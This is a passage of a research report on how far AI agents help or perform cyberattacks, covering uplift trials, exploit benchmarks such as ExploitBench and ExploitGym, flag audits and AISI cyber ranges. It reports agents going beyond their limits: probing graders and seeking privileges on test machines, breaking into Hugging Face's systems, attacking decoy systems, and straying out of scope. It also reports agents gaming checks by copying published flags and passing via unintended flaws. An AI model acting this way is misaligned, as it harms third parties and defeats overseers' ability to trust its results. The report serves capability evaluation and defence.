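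The time and cost figures may be slightly too low, because in one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. Sperisen and colleagues warn defenders that an agent could similarly take advantage of an earlier break-in that the victim had only partly cleaned up.

The targets also did not respond to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect an attack and respond, partly because they expected simulated networks without defenders to become too easy for agents. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest models had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). Real cases also suggest that skill is becoming a weaker guide to danger. After reviewing 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that the old ways of telling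 high-risk attackers from low-risk ones now work less well.

### Better models, a shell, and no one in between

RAND's retest does not separate the effect of better models from the effect of giving them a shell and removing the person in between. To do that, RAND would have needed to run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges and give the 2026 models to a new group of novices as chatbots. It did neither, but other studies provide some evidence.

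Shell access by itself does little for a model that is too weak to use it. Alongside their 2024 human study, Wan and colleagues let Llama 3 models run commands on their own against a machine with known vulnerabilities. In 85 runs, the models found services and open ports efficiently but never carried out a successful exploit.

With a capable model, the chat window can become the bottleneck. Hacking involves many small attempts, most of which fail in ways that suggest what to try next. In an invented example, a task takes 40 attempts, and a person needs three minutes to read each suggestion, run it and paste back the result. The person spends two hours, mostly on clerical work, while an agent that takes 15 seconds per attempt needs ten minutes. The person also decides what the model gets to see. If they pass on each result accurately 95 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through all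 40 without leaving out something important is only 13 per cent. People can correct some of these mistakes if they recognise them, but novices are the least likely to do so.

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) organised a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university. They used 17 new challenges so that solutions could not already be in the models' training data. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and used an AI assistant that recorded their conversations. Most of the 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a competition.

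Tang and colleagues concluded that the players often limited results more than the model's reasoning did. Players wrote vague requests and left out context the model needed. Many had intended to work alongside the assistant, but under time pressure they handed it whole tasks. Less experienced players repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer, while experts supplied technical detail and got better results. The players mostly blamed the AI, complaining of flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that did not work. Some of those complaints were surely fair, but the researchers suspect that players also had trouble carrying out sound solutions.

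The researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges, in 12 combinations of model and scaffold. The best earned 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. That comparison favours the agents a little, since the researchers could pick the best of 12 afterwards and some of the models offered by the players' assistant may have been weaker. Comparing the agents with each other is more informative. With weak models, all scaffolds did about equally badly, but with better models, scaffolds that supported long plans and interactive tools did much better than restrictive ones. So the best available explanation of RAND's two results is probably that by 2026 the models were good enough for the chat window to limit their performance.

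The competition had no control group, so it cannot show how much the assistant helped the players. Some players who knew little about security but had used AI on many security problems scored competitively, while some with more security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. Practice with AI may therefore substitute for part of the skill that an attacker used to need. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) reports a related pattern from a 2025 student competition. Autonomous agents and human-agent hybrids completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tools than people who worked with a model step by step. Entrants could have sorted themselves by ability in this competition too, so the difference may not be due to the agents alone.

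### Professionals with a coding agent

By late 2026, it was already unusual for professionals to use AI mainly through a chatbot. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them apparently in mainland China. Of those who had used AI for penetration testing in the past year, 8.8 per cent relied mainly on chat, while 54.1 per cent mainly used general coding agents.

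Yu and colleagues also ran the trial that comes closest to filling the gap between RAND's two studies. They recruited 40 penetration testers, most with sustained or extensive experience, and matched them in pairs by experience. They randomly assigned one tester in each pair to work with a coding agent and the other to work without any language model. Each tester had eight hours to test a copy of the same simulated company network, which had an outer zone reachable from outside and several internal networks behind a firewall. Independent experts scored each confirmed finding from one to eight points for severity.

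| | With agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Mean number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers with findings on internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers who strayed outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the agent had both the higher score and more findings, and the differences were statistically significant (adjusted p < 0.001). The share of testers who reached internal systems was 50 percentage points higher with the agent. Although each group had only 20 people, a rough 95 per cent interval that ignores the pairing runs from 24 to 76 points, which is well above zero, unlike RAND's estimates.

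Experts, then, can gain a great deal from the agent, and more than just time. Testers who used it had 2.7 times as many findings, which might be the result of doing familiar work faster. But they were also more than four times as likely to get into the internal networks. Of the 20 unaided testers, 17 found nothing there because they did not get in within eight hours.

The trials differed in several ways besides the use of agents or chatbots, so comparing this result with RAND's 5-point gain for technical participants doesn't isolate the effect of agents. Yu and colleagues had more skilled testers and a newer model, and they chose a configuration that seldom refused authorised work. They also gave credit for every confirmed weakness, so help with part of an attack raised the score. RAND's pass-or-fail measure missed such help if the participant didn't complete the whole chain.

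Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone, so they tested all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend (people, AI, and people with AI). Alone, the agent made 22 findings and scored 76 points, more than the average tester who had its help, but it never reached the internal networks. It kept working on a target that yielded findings but no way into those networks. One tester who hit the same dead end told the agent to try a different system, and got in. Yu and colleagues conclude that people were still needed for deeper progress. Their evidence is thin, because they ran the agent alone only once.

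The agent also made testers' attacks more alike. Of the 13 who reached internal systems with its help, 12 entered through the same system. Two unaided testers got in by another route that did not work for anyone using the agent. Lohn's calculation of how defences hold up against repeated attacks treats attempts as independent, but if many attackers use the same model, their attempts may fail together, and closing one popular way in could stop most of them. The highest individual score, 158, went to a tester working without AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported something similar from Hack The Box's data, in which teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

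Testers with the agent produced more but also made more errors. The experts who checked the findings rejected about a quarter of those from testers with the agent, compared with about a fifth of those from the unaided group. The agent and its users also made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 in the unaided group, although four people were responsible for most of the 505. A professional who does this could face legal trouble or damage a system. Criminals don't work within a permitted scope, but stray activity of this kind might reveal their intrusion.

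Using the model cost roughly $7.50, about 5 per cent of the 1,000 yuan that each tester received. That expense would be negligible for a company or an attacker. However, the trial used one simulated network and one model, so the size of the gain could be quite different with others.

### Trials with defenders

Defenders have also taken part in trials, though with narrower tasks. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model helped people detect attacks. Participants with AI help wrongly flagged fewer legitimate emails in a 34-person phishing experiment and missed fewer attacks in a separate 24-person experiment on network intrusions. Some of the improvement remained when people went back to working alone, which suggests they had learned from the model.

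These participants judged evidence they were given. Defenders also have to find flaws in their own systems, install fixes and remove intruders, and an agent with a shell might help with all of these tasks. Tariq and colleagues measured gains in different units from the hacking trials, so comparing the results cannot show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. A trial could measure that by giving agents to attackers, defenders, both or neither on the same network and recording how often the attackers succeed.

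## Tests of exploit writing

Laboratory tests of exploit writing measure that skill alone, whereas trials with people show whether a model helped someone finish a job but seldom which skill made the difference. Testers put a flawed program on an isolated computer, tell an agent to break into it, and check how much control the agent gains. Nobody helps the agent, so the tests measure what a model can do by itself rather than how much it helps a person.

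In May 2026, publicly available models wrote a full exploit for only one of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the model that succeeded was working inside its developer's own coding tool. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 41. Part of that improvement came from generous scoring and from flaws the model remembered from its training, and newer tests give some idea of how much.

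### Why a crash is weak evidence

The easiest way to test exploit writing is to see whether the model can make a program crash, and many benchmarks test only that. CyberGym, for example, covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects, but a model succeeds mainly by producing an input that reproduces the crash. Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that testing only for crashes leaves out the hard part.

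A crash shows that a program mishandles a certain input, and the victim may notice only that a browser tab closes. An attacker usually wants the program to run code the attacker has chosen. That requires turning an uncontrolled error into reliable control over the program's memory, which several protections in modern software are designed to prevent. Programmers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs, to find crashes without understanding them, but no comparable brute-force tool turns crashes into exploits.

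Attacks on websites often succeed or fail in a single step. For programs such as browsers and operating systems, however, a test that counts crashes could give similar scores to a dangerous model and one that is only a nuisance.

### How ExploitBench works

Lee and Brumley's benchmark uses 41 recent, since-fixed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a difficult target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The agent receives V8's source code, a short description of the flaw, the developers' published fix and ordinary programming tools, but no example of an attack.

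The benchmark divides progress into 16 levels, in five groups. The agent first has to reach the faulty code, then trigger the fault. Next it has to gain some control of memory inside the "V8 sandbox", a barrier meant to contain the damage from flaws in V8, and then access memory outside the sandbox. In the last group, it takes over the program's execution and runs its own code (arbitrary code execution).

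A program checks each level, so no person or language model has to judge whether the agent's claim of success is true. For the lower levels, the program compares how the flawed and repaired versions of V8 respond. For the higher levels, it gives the exploit a challenge with a randomly chosen answer, which the exploit can produce only if it has the control that level requires. The program repeats the challenge three times with the memory rearranged, and the exploit must pass every time.

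Each agent had 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because a slow or expensive service would otherwise make a model look less capable. Every model made three attempts at each flaw and got credit for a level if any attempt reached it.

| Model | Reached faulty code | Triggered fault | Some control inside sandbox | Some access outside sandbox | Ran its own code |
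|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number is a count of flaws out of 41. Mythos Preview was an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public, and the other eight models were publicly available. Mythos Preview triggered faults with 37 flaws and got code to run with 18, while GPT-5.5 triggered faults with 27 and got code to run with none. Counting only triggered faults would have made the gap between the two models look smaller.

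The figures for control of memory are the most informative. The first column is of little use, because an agent that has the fix can see which lines the developers changed. Many fixes also come with a small test that triggers the fault, which makes the task in the second column easier too.

Anthropic ran the Claude models itself. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company then gave the results and full transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. This is weaker evidence than a test run entirely by outsiders, but the automatic checks leave little room to interpret the transcripts generously.

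One of Mythos Preview's exploits surprised Lee, an exploit researcher. It followed a plan he had once discussed with someone who had written an earlier exploit for the same flaw, and which they had dismissed as too complex. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while the published ones depended partly on luck.

### Whether more turns or better tools would help

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models failed for lack of reasoning ability, not for lack of turns. Their best evidence is that failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, rather than mostly at the limit. Their own timings do not support their other argument, that each step up the ladder takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically gained its first control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns and began running its own code between turns 110 and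 200.

In one of the paper's two secondary sets of runs, the software around the model sent it reminders to submit partial work, to wrap up when few turns remained, and to continue if it stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because connection errors ended many of its attempts. Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 16 flaws, down from 18. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws on which it did so either with or without the reminders.

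In the other set, GPT-5.5 worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It exploited one flaw to run its own code, the only full success by any public model in the study. Without Codex, it had already come within one level of full success on the same flaw, so the tool helped it complete the last step. Codex also cut the average cost of an attempt from $51 to $10.

Attempts by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 in Codex gives about $1,200 for its single success. One success is far too few to establish a rate, but it suggests that an attacker who needed a working exploit for any one of the flaws might have done nearly as well with the weaker, cheaper model. Both figures are far above the $30 to $150 that Heelan's agents needed for a much smaller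 JavaScript program.

### Scores since May 2026

In July, the British and American government testing institutes used the benchmark to assess Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's report on the institutes' results.

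These percentages include credit for partial progress. If a score is the average share of the 16 levels that a model reached, a score of 32 per cent means about five levels per flaw, which an agent can reach without escaping the sandbox. Kimi K3 used none of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. Like the 0 successes in 41 attempts that Vauda cites, Kimi K3's zero does not rule out a low success rate.

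The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, and Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters within days of the assessment. Kimi K3 could therefore have been more useful to an attacker without special access, even though it was the weaker model.

Developers' own scores rose through the summer. LLM Stats, which collects such figures, lists 78 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 70 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, says that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on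 this benchmark.

Running code is one of the 16 levels, so a score of 100 per cent means that Astra ran code at least once for every flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had five attempts at each flaw, compared with three in Lee and Brumley's study. Astra got the full score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. These runs used a version without production safeguards, and the version OpenAI released in September refuses to write exploits.

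### Remembered flaws

Fixes for all 41 flaws, and write-ups of some, were public before the newest models were trained, so a model might remember an exploit instead of working one out. Lee and Brumley designed their checks partly to prevent this. Copied exploits often contain memory addresses that are valid only once, and these fail when the checker rearranges the memory. In the main runs, agents submitted 429 exploits with fixed addresses, and none received credit. Lee and Brumley saw agents use general techniques from their training, as a human specialist would, and do not claim to have ruled out memorisation.

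OpenAI found that this defence can be bypassed. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw in the same old version of V8 and used that to run its own code. The attempt passed because the automatic checker confirms that the exploit works but not that it uses the intended flaw. The second flaw would be just as useful to an attacker facing that old version, but the success is not evidence that the model can exploit a new flaw from its description.

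To reduce the effect of memorisation, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Agents had to run their own code both in V8 and in official releases of Chrome. Astra scored 39 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 per cent. OpenAI thinks the 300-turn limit held Sol back, because Sol scored 11.5 per cent at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. That result also weakens Lee and Brumley's argument that the number of turns hardly matters, at least for models close to success.

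Astra's fall from 100 to 39 per cent cannot be attributed to memory alone, because the newer test also had a harder target, and some of its flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all. The tests probably also score repeated attempts differently. The first gave full credit if any of five attempts worked, while the second figure is presumably an average over attempts, since 39 per cent of 20 flaws is not a whole number.

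That difference alone could have a large effect. If each attempt had a 39 per cent chance and attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 92 per cent of the time. The real gain from extra attempts would be smaller, because flaws differ in difficulty and a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent in four. Four independent attempts at the one-attempt rate would have solved 96 per cent.

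The 39 per cent score is the better guide to how often one attempt by Astra exploits a new flaw in Chrome's engine, while the perfect score shows what it can eventually achieve on older flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on both tests.

### Other targets, with protections on and off

An agent could do well on a benchmark built on a single program because it knows that program. ExploitGym covers a wider range. Researchers from several universities published it at about the same time as ExploitBench, and its first version contained 898 previously fixed flaws in ordinary programs, in V8 and in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn these into an exploit and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It gets no credit for partial progress.

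Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17 per cent, using the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months earlier, succeeded on 15. Including successes through other flaws raises the totals to 226 and 36. The lower totals measure whether a model can exploit the flaw it was given, while the higher ones are closer to what an attacker cares about. Some of the extra successes may have required the model to find another flaw for itself.

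In these tests, the researchers turned off some of the targets' protections, including the V8 sandbox. That makes V8 much easier to exploit, since four of the eight public models stalled at the sandbox on ExploitBench. Results with protections off can still show whether a model understands a flaw, but they should not be used to estimate how many up-to-date systems the model could break into.

ExploitBench keeps V8's protections on, but running code inside V8 gives an attacker control of only one browser tab. The browser puts a further barrier around each tab, so an attacker who wants to control the whole computer usually needs a second exploit. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on a version of V8 that the attacker had not been able to examine, or whether they could deliver a useful payload without detection by security software.

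By September, OpenAI had reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28.4 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI tested its own models without the benchmark's six-hour limit, but says they are fast enough that this makes little difference. Comparing these scores with Mythos Preview's 17 per cent exaggerates progress, because the earlier runs lasted only two hours and the newer version of the benchmark has 869 tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at skills such as exploit development, which suggests that much of the difference between their scores comes from the changed test conditions.

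Specialised training may also matter. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives an ExploitGym score of 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work that OpenAI released to verified defenders in June. OpenAI built it on a general model two generations older than Astra, yet it scored nearly as high as Astra did.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The test used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered the attacks. Each model had eight attempts per contract, in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next best model. The dollar total depends on how much the contracts held as well as how hard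 they were to exploit, so one contract with a large balance can dominate it. The models also had to find the flaws themselves, which neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym requires.

### Supplied flaws and discovered flaws

Success used to depend on whether the model was told about the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws. It exploited 87 per cent of them when given their public descriptions, but only 7 per cent, or one of the 15, without them. The other models they tested exploited none, even with the descriptions.

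The study showed early on that a model could act on a published warning. GPT-4's high success rate is hardly comparable with the lower scores of most of the 2026 models in the ExploitBench table, because the tasks were different. Many of the 2024 flaws were in websites and small open-source packages, where an attacker does not need to gain control of a program's memory step by step.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise warns against conflating finding flaws with writing exploits. A test that supplies the flaw measures only exploit writing. Such a test is still realistic, since anyone can learn about a flaw in an open-source program by reading the published fix. These tests are therefore most relevant to attacks that occur after a fix is published but before it is installed.

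To exploit a zero-day, a model has to find the flaw as well as write the exploit. By September 2026, OpenAI had evidence that Astra could do both. While trying to exploit the 20 recent V8 flaws, the model found two others that nobody had reported and used them in its exploits. OpenAI then had it attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without supplying a flaw. Up to 64 copies could work together. Human experts monitored safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the agents away from dead ends.

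Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run code on the computer. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control. These demonstrations on two targets show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed, because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs failed.

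In another of OpenAI's tests, agents attacked 22 components similar to those in the company's own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an external evaluation that Irregular ran with OpenAI's cooperation. It included 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Irregular had not planted any flaws, so the agent had to find its own way in, sometimes through a publicly known flaw. Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. In one of its successes, Astra wrote an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. The exploit would let an attacker who could reach the database over a network run commands on its server.

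| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty were not very good. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium, so it is hard to say what a model that clears one level can do next. The score of zero on the elite challenges is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because there were only seven.

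Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, whereas OpenAI says that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both statements can be true if the testers chose different targets or defined "hardened" differently. When a browser attack succeeded in Irregular's tests, the testers had disabled the barrier around the tab. OpenAI also let dozens of agents work for more than a day. Neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to tell which of these differences matters, partly because some of the flaws may still be open to attack.

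Progress on Irregular's smaller tasks was uneven. From Sol to Astra, the average success rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evasion, which means avoiding detection. This fits Heelan's expectation that models would master exploit writing before they could operate reliably while defenders were watching, but two scores from one set of 22 tasks are weak evidence for it.

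### Whether the agent did what the score implies

Capture-the-flag tasks and ExploitGym rely on a flag, a hidden piece of text that a computer can check instantly. But an agent may be able to get the flag without carrying out the attack the task is meant to measure.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined how agents found the flags in 240 capture-the-flag challenges from four widely used collections. The challenges included exploit writing and other kinds of puzzle, such as code-breaking and digital forensics. Agents using six models made 1,435 attempts and found 1,056 correct flags. The researchers then reconstructed what each agent had done before the flag appeared.

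For 72.9 per cent of the flags, the record showed that the agent had carried out an attack. For another 10.9 per cent, the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The remaining 16.2 per cent were supported by neither an attack nor an accepted derivation. Of these, 151 were exposed somewhere the agent could read them, and the agent remembered or looked up the answer in only 17 cases.

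Two of the cases would count as successes on an ordinary scoreboard, even though neither agent worked out the flag from its target. One agent failed to download the program it was supposed to examine, remarked that the challenge was well known, and gave the correct flag. The other could not connect to its target and copied the flag from the organisers' published solution, which it found online.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an executed attack, every model's score fell by between 17 and 23 per cent, and the ranking of the models changed. The share of flags without such backing depended more on the challenges than on the models, ranging from 8.6 per cent to 31 per cent across collections. Scores from different collections therefore need different corrections.

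Language models made most of these classifications, so they contain some errors. When security researchers rechecked a tenth of the cases without seeing the system's verdicts, they agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that it lacked an attack. An unsupported flag also does not prove that the model was incapable of the attack, because an agent that finds the answer exposed has no reason to carry the attack out.

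New challenges remove some of this uncertainty. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents solved 14.4 per cent of a reused set of challenges but only 6.3 per cent of those in live competitions. The live competitions may have been harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole gap. In the same study, web search raised agents' scores from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent, and some of the extra answers came from published solutions. Suites of small tasks that test individual skills, such as the one AISI grades into four levels of difficulty, are also less prone to this problem if their makers keep the answers private.

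More capable agents can go further in search of shortcuts. In the main ExploitBench runs, Lee and Brumley's audit found 19 cases in which agents tried to inspect the grading system or gain extra privileges on the test machine. The benchmark's controls blocked all of them. A more serious failure occurred with ExploitGym, when agents working on the benchmark broke into the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

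OpenAI afterwards added decoy targets to some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of the assigned program. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in about half of the tests. Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. The updated version of ExploitGym also keeps agents offline. A score obtained through such shortcuts doesn't measure performance on the assigned task, but an agent that takes one by breaking into a real company's systems has still demonstrated hacking skill.

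## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks

In an exploit test, an agent tries to break into one program, often with the flaw already identified. On a cyber range, the agent pursues a goal across a network of simulated computers, so it has to work out which machines matter, what to do with what it finds, and when to abandon an approach. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had finished one of its ranges for the first time, in three attempts out of ten. In December, it reported that two newer models had solved a much harder range in every completed run. No security team was defending that network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But nobody had deliberately left a way in, and the models did original research to get through.

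### What a range adds to single tasks

During an attack on a network, an agent may learn something on one computer that becomes useful only hours later, on another. The agent therefore needs a plan, a record of what it has tried, and a way to notice when it has gone wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that simulated networks, called ranges, are built because even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts weeks.

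An agent can become far better at completing whole attacks without learning any new hacking technique, by checking its work and retrying the steps that fail. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attack. The agent will finish only 19 per cent of the time (0.95^32). If it instead notices each failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, it will complete each step 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole attack 92 per cent of the time. The example is simplified, because real steps vary in difficulty and an agent that doesn't know how to do something will usually fail the second time too.

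*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that managing a long job is a separate skill from security knowledge. Lin and colleagues built a scaffold that keeps a task list and notes, summarises its progress so it can work for many hours, and delegates work to other copies of the model. The scaffold made almost no difference on capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of them with it and 45.9 per cent with a simpler scaffold, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On a real university network, GPT-5 outscored five of ten professional testers with the new scaffold but scored lower than all ten with the simpler one. Each combination had only one run on the network, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But both runs used the same model, with the same security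 knowledge, so the scaffold is the most likely explanation.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a weak route for it to find. The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations.

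In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginners' security tasks. AISI has since tested a series of models on The Last Ones, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o from that year. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The oldest models could use only 10 million tokens, a tenth of the newer models' limit, so the comparison somewhat understates their ability.

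Mythos Preview's runs were uneven. Three completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6 managed in a typical run. That comparison is a little unfair to Mythos Preview, because it sets only its failures against all of Opus 4.6's runs. Still, much of the improvement came from a few runs that got past whatever stopped the rest, as we would expect if progress depends on getting through a few hard stages. The average number of steps rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of complete attacks rose from none to three.

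Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower at first. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested a version of the same model saved further into its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

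Ten attempts are too few to measure these success rates well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never finished that range. AISI concludes that its estimate of the best available models' abilities can change noticeably even when no new model is released. GPT-5.5's result matters because, unlike Mythos Preview, the model was available to the public, though with safeguards.

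Neither range had human defenders or the security software that companies normally run, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. From its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The results are also limited because each range contained a planted route that its designers thought an attacker could find. On a real network, an attacker may spend days looking for a route that does not exist.

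### Finding the weak service on 300 servers

A test from June 2026 measured whether agents could tell vulnerable targets from secure ones. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that academic researchers tested 19 models on 300 servers. Each server ran one vulnerable service (a program that accepts connections from other computers) alongside one or three secure ones. The agents had general security tools, but nobody told them which service was vulnerable or how to exploit it.

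The weakest model broke into 10.7 per cent of the servers and the strongest into 69.3 per cent. Both open-weight and proprietary models were tested, and more generally capable models tended to do better. Each server was a separate target, so an agent never had to move from one machine to another or retain what it had learned for hours. The test therefore resembles attempts on many separate targets more than an intrusion into one large network, and its results apply mainly to attackers who don't mind which victims they get.

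For those attackers, the 69.3 per cent figure could easily mislead. Every server in the test had a flaw, but most servers on the internet probably have none the agent could use. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and only one server in a hundred is vulnerable. The best model would then break into about 0.7 per cent of the servers it tried, at roughly $290 per success, compared with less than $3 if every server were vulnerable. An agent could cut this cost a great deal by quickly recognising secure servers and moving on. Success rates on servers that are all vulnerable can't measure that skill, which may matter more to such an attacker than a few extra percentage points of success.

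As Tech Times notes, the test also did not measure whether an agent could stay undetected, move through a company's network or steal anything of value. The article cites earlier research, CAIBench, in which models scored about 70 per cent on tests of security knowledge but only 20 to 40 per cent in scenarios with several steps of attack and defence. The number of steps alone cannot explain the drop, because answering questions is very different from operating a computer. The drop is still a good reason not to infer much about a model's practical ability from its knowledge of security.

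### Agents and professionals on a live university network

Lin and colleagues tested agents on the working computer science networks of a large research university, rather than on networks with planted flaws. The networks had about 8,000 devices, with firewalls, monthly scans for vulnerabilities and deadlines for fixing them. The researchers recruited ten professional penetration testers, paid each $2,000, and asked them to spend at least ten hours looking for vulnerabilities. Each tester got the same kind of student-level account. The researchers ran two versions of their own agent for 16 hours, but counted only what each found in the first ten.

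They scored each finding for technical difficulty and potential harm, and lowered the score if the tester had confirmed a flaw without exploiting it.

| Entrant | Findings submitted | Findings confirmed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| Researchers' agent, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
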